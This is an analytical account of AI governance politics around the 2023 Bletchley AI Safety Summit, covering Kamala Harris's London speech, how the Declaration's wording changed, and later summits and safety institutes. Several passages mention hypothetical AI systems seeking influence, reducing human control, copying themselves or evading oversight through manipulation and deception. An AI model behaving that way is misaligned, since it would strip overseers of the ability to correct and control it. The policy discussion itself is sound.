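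The UK government's own discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, further weakens the case for separating the two kinds of risk. Officials published it on 25 October after getting comments from reviewers including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. It divides the dangers of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and discusses societal harms first, covering false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. It explains, for example, that removing race or gender from training data seldom prevents discrimination, because a model can often infer them from names and addresses.

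The paper describes biased output as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system is doing something its developers did not intend. Researchers who fear losing control of AI describe that problem in almost the same words. The officials reported that experts disagreed sharply about loss of control and that some thought the subject distracted from present harms. They also stated that the paper was not government policy. Still, if discrimination is a risk of frontier AI and has a similar cause to loss of control, it is hard to see why a summit on frontier AI should have left discrimination mainly to others.

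### The roundtables

On 1 November the guests split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who also signed the attendees' statement, chaired the roundtable on risks to society. The UK government published the chairs' conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

Her group borrowed the language of the extinction framing, calling AI's known social risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to clarify how existing laws on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to set standards through their own purchasing. It also recommended tests that measure effects on society and continue after a model's release. Like the People's Panel, it wanted governments to involve ordinary citizens, for example by including them, and young people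 in particular, on advisory boards.

The roundtable on loss of control was more cautious than those who wrote the letter might have expected. Its participants concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, and that nobody knew whether people could ever build a system able to escape human control. But they could not rule it out, and they suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development. Seven months after the pause letter, an official British document mentioned a pause as a possible policy, although the government was careful to publish it only as chair of the summit.

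Civil society had a much smaller role on the second day. Clifford told MPs that Donelan chaired a session for governments only, while Sunak met like-minded governments and nine AI companies. At Sunak's session, the companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. This agreement was the summit's most concrete result, but it was not binding and did not cover discrimination or working conditions. In its closing statement as chair, the UK government likewise described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", then noted that guests had also discussed AI's wider effects on society.

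### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings on the understanding that they would be AI safety summits. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the guests from academia and civil society at Seoul in May 2024 again included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute. At an event techUK hosted before that meeting, Donelan joined the heads of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the British Academy on a panel that included nobody from a union.

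The agenda changed more at later summits. France called its meeting in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and made AI in the public interest and the future of work two of its five themes. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, with social inclusion among its themes. Both hosts dropped "safety" from the title. These changes addressed much of the letter's complaint about remote risks. They did not by themselves give unions and affected communities the equal seat they had asked for, because governments still negotiated the final statements.

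## Kamala Harris's speech in London

On the afternoon of 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Harris gave a 15-minute speech to about 250 guests at the US Embassy in London. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity, but said governments also had to deal with the harm it was already doing. Campaigners had been telling Rishi Sunak much the same. However, most of her phrases and examples have precedents in White House documents or in her own career, so it is hard to show that the campaigners supplied them.

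### The note to reporters

Half an hour before Harris began, her office sent reporters a background note, reproduced in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). In it, an unnamed White House official wrote that "many voices" wanted governments and companies to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats". Harris agreed that those threats were profound, but she was using her visit to draw attention to bias, discrimination and false information. The official added that she had often asked, "existential to whom?"

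The official did not name anyone who wanted an overriding focus on catastrophe, and few of the people who had warned of extinction wanted one. The extinction statement's signatories wanted the risk to be a priority "alongside" other dangers, and Dan Hendrycks, who organised it, had said regulators could manage present harms too. The British summit came closer to that focus, since its organisers had left discrimination and misinformation mainly to other forums.

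The note also lists questions that Harris thought should guide policy, including whose biases end up in the code, who suffers most and "Who has been at the table?" She did not ask these questions in the speech, and they are closer to the ethics researchers' complaints about power than anything she said there.

### Two kinds of threat

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI's possible benefits to medicine, farming and the climate. She then described cyberattacks on a new scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people called these existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She did not explain how the deaths of millions could lead to human extinction.

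In both of her examples, people use AI as a weapon. She did not mention AI escaping human control, although Sunak had warned six days earlier that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", as ITPro Today reported. Biden's executive order, issued two days before the speech, had also covered that risk. She therefore accepted the part of the extinction framing that is easiest for a security official to believe. The speech left unclear whether she took seriously the fear that AI might develop dangerous goals of its own.

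Harris then turned to threats that were "currently causing harm" and that "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples:

- an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm;
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father who goes to prison because of biased face-recognition software;
- people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-generated falsehoods.

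After each one she asked whether the harm was not existential for him, for her, for his family or for democracy.

These problems need different remedies. Better testing and a right of appeal could help the older man and the young father, because software made mistakes in their cases. The abusive partner's software did what he wanted, so the woman needs a law against what he did or limits on the tools he used. False information is even harder to remedy, because there is no single decision to correct and governments that try to suppress it may also suppress legitimate speech.

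Harris concluded that anyone defining AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. British officials had already defined safety broadly enough to include harm to one person. They disagreed with her mainly about what an international summit should discuss.

### The two meanings of "existential"

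Critics can accuse Harris of equivocation, which means using two senses of a word, here "existential", as if they were one. A threat that feels existential to one person may ruin that person's life, but a threat to humanity's existence could leave nobody alive. A columnist in The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, wrote that she "abuses the term".

The charge would succeed against the following argument:

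1. Existential threats demand global action.
2. Losing a healthcare plan is an existential threat to the person who loses it.
3. Losing a healthcare plan therefore demands global action.

The argument fails because "existential" has different meanings in its two premises, but Harris did not make that argument in London. She said that present harms "feel" existential and that they "also demand our action". Whether they demand action does not depend on what anyone calls them. At that point in the speech, she used the phrase "global action" only for the threats to humanity, though the official who wrote the background note had applied it to present harms as well.

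Harris was less careful the next day, when she said in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (Harris, 2023) that the definition of an existential threat "may differ depending on who is involved". If the definition changes from person to person, almost any serious harm can qualify, and governments can no longer use the word to pick out dangers that nobody could recover from. The New York Times had gone further in its headline, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", which the White House included in a list of press coverage in *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*.

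Harris did not explain how governments should choose between addressing AI's present harms and addressing the threat of extinction. Governments can pass laws on both, but they have to decide which officials to hire and which bills to bring forward first. She said only that "we must manage all these dangers". To rank them, she would have needed to compare how likely each was, how many people it would hurt and how much good a government could do. She did not make the plausible case for putting present harms first, which is that they were certain to be happening and officials already knew some of the remedies.

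*Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), a hostile review in The Spectator Australia, raised a different objection, that people were causing all four harms long before AI. Insurers already cut off older customers by mistake, and police arrested the wrong men. The reviewer thought AI was meant to compensate for human error. It is fair to ask for this comparison, since software that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces could reduce the harm. But software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, and the people affected may find nobody who can explain it. The objection also applies to Harris's catastrophic examples, because people made biological weapons and attacked computer networks without AI.

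The same reviewer complained that "not everything is about civil rights" and that sometimes the danger really is that AI might kill everyone. The reviewer acknowledged that Harris had said as much a few minutes into the speech.

### What she announced

The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists seven measures to accompany the speech.

| Measure | What it involved | Main concern |
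|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Testing for dangerous capabilities, and technical guidance for regulators on discrimination, privacy and watermarks | Both kinds of risk |
| Draft OMB guidance | Safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI, open to public comment | Present harms |
| Declaration on military AI | Legal review, training and rigorous testing | Armed forces |
| Funders' network | More than $200 million from ten foundations | Mostly present harms |
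| Blocking fraudulent calls | An online competition to build software that detects AI-generated voices | Present harms |
| Labelling of content | International standards for identifying official and AI-generated material | Present harms |
| Pledge on government AI | Talks with the 38 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition | Present harms |

The US AI Safety Institute came closest to addressing the full spectrum of AI risks in practice. It was to evaluate powerful models, partly through red-teaming, and to help regulators identify discriminatory algorithms. It could not itself stop a company from releasing a model.

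Of the seven measures, only the draft guidance would lead to binding rules, and those rules would have done little for the people in Harris's examples. They might have helped the older man if a federal agency had decided on his healthcare, or the young father if federal officers had arrested him, but they did not cover a private insurer or a city police force using its own software. Congress did not make it a federal crime to publish explicit deepfakes without consent until the Take It Down Act of May 2025.

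Harris recognised that these measures were not enough. She called the companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that, without regulation, some technology companies had put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. She wanted Congress to pass AI and privacy laws, and pointed out that privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies.

The White House listed 31 countries that had joined the United States in endorsing the military declaration, though Harris said 30 in the speech. American officials had first issued the declaration in February 2023, before the pause letter, so that spring's argument about extinction did not influence it.

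Harris may also have affected the timing of the executive order. In a Politico article that appears in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024), several officials said she had pressed colleagues for a timetable so she could arrive in London with a finished order. Her aides had a reason to give her credit. If the officials were right, Sunak's summit may have helped speed up the order.

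### The foundations' $200 million

The ten foundations were the Packard, Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Heising-Simons and Open Society foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network and the Wallace Global Fund. Harris said they had joined "in response to my call" and had "already made an initial commitment of $200 million". The White House called the pledge "unprecedented".

The foundations' own announcements make the $200 million sound much less like new money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the members as "already investing more than $200 million". The Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* refers to $200 million that they "have" invested in the field. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that the coalition would invest at least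 that much, but that its members had begun distributing grants. None of these sources separates new grants from old ones, so they don't show how much Harris's call added.

The foundations did promise to work together. According to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, they would coordinate new projects and meet in 2024 with people from several sectors to review progress. They had five priorities:

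1. Protect democracy and people's rights and freedoms.
2. Use AI to improve people's lives.
3. Help workers to benefit from AI and to influence its use.
4. Make AI models and companies more transparent and accountable.
5. Support international rules.

The foundations did not make preventing an AI catastrophe a separate priority, but they listed national and international security among the things AI threatened, and international rules could help address that threat.

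Five months after the extinction statement, ten large funders publicly committed to work on present harms, which is some evidence against the claim that extinction warnings had diverted money from that work. But these funders were never the most likely to stop funding it. Ford, for example, had funded research by Joy Buolamwini's and Timnit Gebru's organisations since at least 2021. Several of the ten later joined a larger coalition, Humanity AI, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy described in *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*.

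### Where the phrases came from

Before Harris spoke, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) used the phrase "full spectrum of risks" on 31 October to describe what she would say. That same day, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Sara Jacobs and 19 colleagues urged her to promote civil rights at the summit, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Ed Markey Urge VP Kamala Harris* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023). They wrote that existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities "must be urgently addressed" (Markey and Jacobs, 2023). Harris did what they asked, but White House officials had evidently settled on the message earlier, since they had spoken of "current and potential risks" in May.

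Harris used "false choice" to describe the choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She did not apply the phrase to the choice between present and future harms, though it would have suited her argument. She had used it since at least July, when she met with civil-rights and consumer groups and called rejecting the false choice a "guiding principle" of the administration, according to The Hill's *Harris huddles with civil rights leaders on AI*.

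Alexandra Reeve Givens used the phrase at that meeting too. In the remarks CDT (2023) published, she added that a tool that fails or discriminates also damages the businesses and agencies relying on it. But the White House note Gaynor circulated shows that Harris already planned to use the phrase. The groups could have suggested it in an earlier conversation, but there is no record of one, and politicians of all kinds call things false choices.

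### Where the examples came from

Harris's career plausibly explains two of her four examples. As California's attorney general, she had led prosecutions for online harassment of women and girls, according to the White House note of July. GZERO Media's *What Kamala Harris means for AI* reports that she also pursued large technology companies over sexual material shared without consent. A deepfake from an abusive partner is a new version of the same crime. The president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against that kind of abuse, was at the July meeting, but Harris had already worked on the problem for years.

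On 2 November, Harris explained her concern about false information to reporters at Bletchley by saying that she had worked on the issue as a prosecutor and on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. That experience is on record, though politicians have reason to present their views as the result of experience.

Harris's career is a weaker explanation for her example of the young father in prison, because prosecutors do not usually campaign about the justice system's mistakes. Advocates had repeatedly described such cases, and this is the example they are most likely to have influenced. In August the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had written to Harris about wrongful arrests of Black men after false face-recognition matches, and Bender and Hanna had begun their Scientific American article with wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.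 But in July, three weeks before the ACLU wrote to her, Harris had already said that she wanted to consider AI's impact "on our systems of justice", according to TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023).

The origin of the healthcare example is unclear. The idea was already public, since the FAccT signatories had warned in June about algorithms that deny people care. Myers West and Kak wrote about people wrongly losing health coverage in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, but their article appeared after the summit. Harris had often spoken about protecting older people, though usually from fraud. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), she recalled defending them from online scammers.

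### How people received the speech

Politico's reporters called the speech "a gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit. White House officials told them that Harris had deliberately brought up AI's present harms and wanted the American approach to be a blueprint for other countries, including Britain.

Sunak told Harris that evening that her speech had been "incredibly significant", and Downing Street dismissed suggestions that she had overshadowed the summit, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures*. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, answered the criticism more directly, telling reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown" because companies were already training models that in some cases were 50 times more powerful than existing ones. That is a good reason to test new models quickly, but it does not help people harmed by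 older, simpler algorithms.

Some people at Bletchley were annoyed about the timing. *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023) reported that Harris had invited several research groups to a private event at the embassy that day, so some guests might have to leave the summit early. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai, said this "undermines the core focus here". A source in Britain's technology department did not mind the American announcements but would "prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

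The speech pleased campaigners. Connected by Data, which had helped to organise the letter to Sunak, repeated Politico's observation that her remarks echoed the concerns of civil-society groups. The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and its allies thanked her nine days later, singling out discriminatory algorithms, threats to democracy and harmful face recognition.

People who worried about catastrophe could also approve of parts of the speech. In July 2024, when Harris was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* presented the speech as evidence that she took AI's risks seriously and wanted laws to address them. The article treated her interest in present harms as additional to her concern about catastrophe. This is a fair reading of what she said, but one sentence about threats to humanity's existence is weak evidence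 of what she would have done about them as president.

Harris had little opportunity to change the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main text, because governments issued it on the day she spoke. On 2 November a reporter asked whether other leaders now understood the full spectrum of risks better. She replied that America's voice had been "significant" and that she had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table", but she named nothing that another government had changed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) claimed that federal agencies had "acted boldly" after the executive order and her calls to action in London. Biden's order had already given the agencies tasks and deadlines, so most of that work would probably have gone ahead without the speech.

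## How the wording of the Bletchley Declaration was settled

In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, a Bloomberg article of 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October that Britain had sent to the other governments. They also reported that officials aimed to finish the wording by 25 October, so the text was probably about a week old when Harris spoke in London. Negotiators removed the word "dangerous" and a description of AI systems seeking influence from the draft, but kept a warning of catastrophe in the final version, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

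### What changed after 16 October

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weight given to misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| Size of the possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
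| Source of that harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Specialised AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Systems whose developers have a special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Standard for all AI | "must be" safe | "should be" safe |
| Measures for testing AI | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

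In the draft, British officials had described one kind of failure, an AI system trying to gain power for itself. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio took that possibility seriously, while Yann LeCun and the DAIR researchers rejected the assumptions behind it. The final wording covers any loss of control that happens because a system does not do what people intended, so a government could sign it without deciding whether AI systems will ever seek power.

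However, the new wording sounds more like researchers who fear losing control of AI than like the sceptics. Those researchers use the word "alignment", and they could accept the final sentence as a short summary of their concern. The change may be partly stylistic, since "unintended issues of control" parallels "intentional misuse", the other danger in the same sentence.

The draft also ranked misuse and loss of control as the most significant risks of frontier AI, and the final text does not. The ranking compared frontier risks only with one another, not with present harms in general. Dropping it meant that the text no longer placed those two risks above others from the same models, such as disinformation, which the final text mentions a sentence or two later. Milligan and Deutsch mentioned cybersecurity and biotechnology as the draft's particular concerns, but not disinformation, though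 the draft may have included it. If negotiators added it after 16 October, it would be a small gain for people worried about present harms, and it would fit with the session on elections that Britain added to the summit programme at about the same time.

The word "dangerous" appears in four of the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted but not in the final text. Someone must have decided to remove it, because it is unlikely to have dropped out of all four by chance. "Harmful" is milder and broader, since people readily call a biased algorithm harmful but seldom call it dangerous.

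Other changes weakened the text without favouring either framing. "Must be" became "should be", and "clear" tests became "appropriate" ones. Neither the people who feared extinction nor those who objected to that fear would have wanted these edits, which look much more like the work of governments that did not want to commit to very much.

The word "catastrophic" stayed in through all these changes, and according to the Bloomberg report, it was the word Sunak most wanted. "Extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the quoted parts of the draft or in the final text. Ten days after the date of the draft, Sunak quoted the whole extinction statement in a speech. Judging from the quotations, he did not ask other governments to endorse it.

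### The two paragraphs about risk

The governments began the Declaration with AI's benefits and then listed areas where people already encounter it, including housing, employment, education, health and justice. Civil-rights groups and unions took most of their examples from these areas. In the third paragraph, on the risks of AI in daily life, the governments welcomed work under way in other forums and the recognition there that human rights, fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and several other matters need attention. They also noted that AI can produce deceptive content, called all these issues "critically important" and said that addressing them was urgent.

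The fourth paragraph is about frontier AI and contains the warning of catastrophe. The governments had just called everyday risks urgent, but they wrote that understanding frontier risks was "especially urgent", which put those risks slightly ahead.

The difference is larger in what the governments promised to do. The agenda near the end of the Declaration is explicitly "for addressing frontier AI risk". Under it, the governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to deal with them, including tests, more openness from companies and more expertise inside government. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. On AI's wider risks, they resolved only to cooperate through existing forums and "other relevant initiatives".

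Connected by Data also noticed this order, summarising that the governments began by recognising existing harms "before focusing on the frontier". A civil servant carrying out the Declaration would have found nearly all the new work in the second half, though someone who read only the list of risks could conclude that the two framings had come out about equal. The second half does not contain the word "discrimination" or any promise to workers.

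Some readers welcomed both halves of the declaration. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who runs an AI programme at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. He was also pleased that governments had mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, which he said mattered for a huge range of systems already in use, many of them affecting vulnerable communities. He added that attention to emerging risks "must not detract" from work on these harms. As his reaction shows, some of the people most concerned about catastrophe also wanted the rights paragraph, so its presence alone is poor evidence that their opponents won something.

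### Where the rights paragraph came from

The governments borrowed much of the rights paragraph from a short section on AI in the declaration that leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, issued in New Delhi in September 2023. Daily Excelsior's *G20 New Delhi Declaration* quotes that section's list of matters that "must be addressed", which runs from human rights and transparency to privacy and data protection. The Bletchley list has the same eleven items in the same order. The only differences are that "biases" became "bias mitigation" and "must be addressed" became "needs to be addressed".

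The G20 leaders also promised a "pro-innovation" approach that "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks" of AI, as Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI* reported, and the Bletchley governments used almost the same words. The heading of the G20 section, which the G20 Research Group (2023) at the University of Toronto lists, ends "Responsibly for Good and for All", and "for good and for all" occurs twice in the Bletchley text. The Bletchley text's hope of fostering "public trust and confidence" in AI goes back to the G20's 2019 summit in Osaka, which the G20 Research Group (2024) describes.

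The G20 Research Group notes that the principles the G20 adopted in Osaka in 2019 already included fairness, transparency and accountability. Those principles drew on a recommendation made the same year by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The vocabulary of the rights paragraph is therefore about four years older than the pause letter and cannot have come from anyone who replied to that letter in 2023.

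The G20's wording would have been an easy choice for negotiators. Sixteen of the 29 signatories at Bletchley, counting the European Union, belonged to the G20 and had accepted the list a few weeks earlier, including the United States, China, India and Britain. A text from the G7 or the OECD would have been harder to use. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, belonged to neither body nor to the Global Partnership on AI, a related group. The British government also described its approach to regulation as "pro-innovation", so Sunak's officials had no reason to resist the term.

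The date the rights paragraph entered the Declaration is unknown. No fuller version of the October draft seems to be public, and the passages quoted from it include nothing from the G20's list. British officials may have included the paragraph from the start, as uncontroversial wording to reassure other governments. Or another government may have asked for it late in the talks, which would have been simple because there was an existing text to copy. The draft's sentence about the frontier slightly favours the earlier date, because it begins "Particular safety risks arise", which reads as though a passage about risks in general came before it. However, that passage could have been a single sentence with no mention of rights or bias.

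### Who wrote in time

If officials met their target of 25 October, the best-known appeals of that autumn came too late to influence the wording. The campaigners' letter to Sunak, Mozilla's statement on openness and Harris's speech all came between 30 October and 1 November. No public record shows whether officials met the target, and such talks often overrun. But Milligan and Deutsch's source said on 19 October that Britain was already close to a final version, and 28 countries and the European Union would have been reluctant to reopen it two days before a summit in response to a letter.

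Earlier criticism had a better chance of influencing the wording. Campaigners had been complaining about the summit's narrow scope since September, and ministers had heard worries about bias and jobs at events around the country. In mid-October, while the draft was circulating, LeCun told the Financial Times that fear of an AI takeover was misguided. Any of these criticisms could have reached a negotiator, but none shares unusual wording with the final text.

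The critics may also have influenced the Declaration indirectly, through their own governments. American officials, for example, had been listening to civil-rights groups since at least July, and they were finishing Biden's executive order in the same weeks as the Declaration. They might therefore have wanted a paragraph on fairness, but this does not show that they asked for one, and every other government also had access to the G20's list.

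Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, attributed the Declaration's character partly to a "flurry of lobbying" before the summit, but did not say who had lobbied whom. He also called the Declaration a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals", and this explanation is better supported.

### What the governments wanted

In the documents that Milligan and Deutsch saw, the European Commission mainly wanted a process for cooperating on frontier safety and a summit approach that fit the EU's own AI legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and on advanced systems that escape control. More about present harms was not its main request. A sentence in the final text allows governments to make "classifications and categorisations of risk", as the EU AI Act does, and the next words, about national circumstances, allow other countries not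 to. This sentence probably shows European influence more clearly than anything in the rights paragraph.

The United States had the closest contact with the British team. Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he and his colleagues spoke to the White House and the Commerce Department weekly and, near the end, daily. He found that American officials divided the risks much as the British did, into misuse and issues of control. It seems unlikely that they removed the description of AI seeking influence, because Biden's executive order, issued two days before the Declaration, referred to models that might evade human control through deception. Still, a government may use bolder wording in its own law than it wants in a joint statement with China.

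The little evidence available suggests that China was not the source of the softer wording. In a later interview, Matt Clifford told ChinaTalk that inviting China had been "pushing on an open door". He was struck in Beijing by how closely people's list of risks matched that of Western AI safety researchers. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he heard about systems that copy themselves and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Meyer noted that several Chinese academics who attended the summit had signed a call for stricter measures against "existential risk to humanity". However, academics and a research institute do not negotiate for the Chinese government, and Clifford had an interest in describing his own diplomacy as a success.

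India had hosted the G20 summit that produced the borrowed list, so it had an obvious reason to like the rights paragraph. The sixth paragraph, on helping developing countries build their own AI expertise, would also have suited India, Kenya, Nigeria and several others. Nobody has said publicly which government proposed either paragraph.

The need for everyone's agreement shaped the text more than any single country's wishes did. Clifford told MPs that he and his colleagues "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", and that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the talks. The final text defines the term at length, while the quoted part of the draft only puts the word "frontier" in inverted commas. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the British had always expected the part of the summit that included every country to be "thin".

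Governments could agree on biological weapons because nearly all of those at Bletchley were already parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. CSIS wrote that all of them were, but Israel, for one, was not. Cyberattacks were more awkward, since the United States regards China as a major source of them. CSIS observed that the discussion at the summit seemed to concern only attackers who do not work for a state. In the Declaration, the governments mentioned cybersecurity but did not mention any attackers.

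The negotiators left open models out of the final text, which neither protects nor discourages the publication of open weights. Clifford said open models were among the questions the negotiations had not settled. For Meta and Mozilla, the omission was at least better than a warning, but it is weak evidence that anyone had persuaded the negotiators.

The UK government did not need other governments' consent for its own account of the summit, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summary records a suggestion that governments should sometimes presume a model to be "dangerous" until its developer proves it safe. Negotiators had removed that word from the Declaration, but it reappeared in the summary within a day. The summary also gives more emphasis to present harms, reporting that participants wanted governments to tackle these with the same energy and urgency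 as frontier risks, but disagreed about which risks should come first. Britain used stronger language about both kinds of risk when it wrote alone, which supports the view that the Declaration was mild because so many governments had to sign it, rather than because one side had won the public argument.

The Declaration did not bind the countries that agreed to it. Clifford told MPs it was "the sense of the countries", not a treaty. A smaller group, which did not include China, was willing to go further the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union took part in the session at which companies agreed to tests for extreme risks.

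### What later texts kept

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of a similar group signed a declaration that gave innovation and inclusion the same standing as safety. The next day, ministers from a wider group issued a statement that was more direct about loss of control than the Bletchley text. They described AI that might evade human oversight, including through manipulation and deception, which is close to the wording British officials first proposed in October 2023. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. That fits the theory that China had wanted softer wording at Bletchley, but India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia did sign, and governments had had six more months to get used to the idea of losing control of AI.

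The balance changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The final statement was mostly about access to AI, sustainability and the future of work, with safety as one aim among several. China, India and about 60 others signed it. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that it did not do enough on national security. In New Delhi a year later, safe and trusted AI was only one of the summit's seven themes. The hosts of both summits also gave much more attention to AI's economic benefits than Britain had in 2023, which is what the industry would have wanted.

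The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley kept the mixture of risks. In a document accompanying the October draft, Britain had proposed that experts from many countries summarise existing research each year. Bengio became the report's chair. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias and privacy as well as weapons and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, again covered both loss of control and AI's effects on jobs.

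Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a similarly wide remit. The UK government promised in the chair's summary that the institute would explore everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The institute had grown out of a taskforce whose advisers included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The taskforce had £100 million to spend by the end of the next financial year, and ministers promised to keep funding at that level until the end of the decade.

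MPs soon asked what the wide remit would mean in practice. On 8 November, Greg Clark, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said Harris had promised that the American institute would give regulators technical guidance on discrimination, and asked whether the British one would do the same. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, said it was too early to be definite. He suggested the institute might study whether AI makes financial crises more likely, and said British regulators such as the Information Commissioner were already acting on their own. Clark replied that Britain seemed to be behind. He noted that the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year.

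In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Like bias, fraud and child abuse are present harms, and criminals were already using AI for both. The institute still had its new name in 2026.
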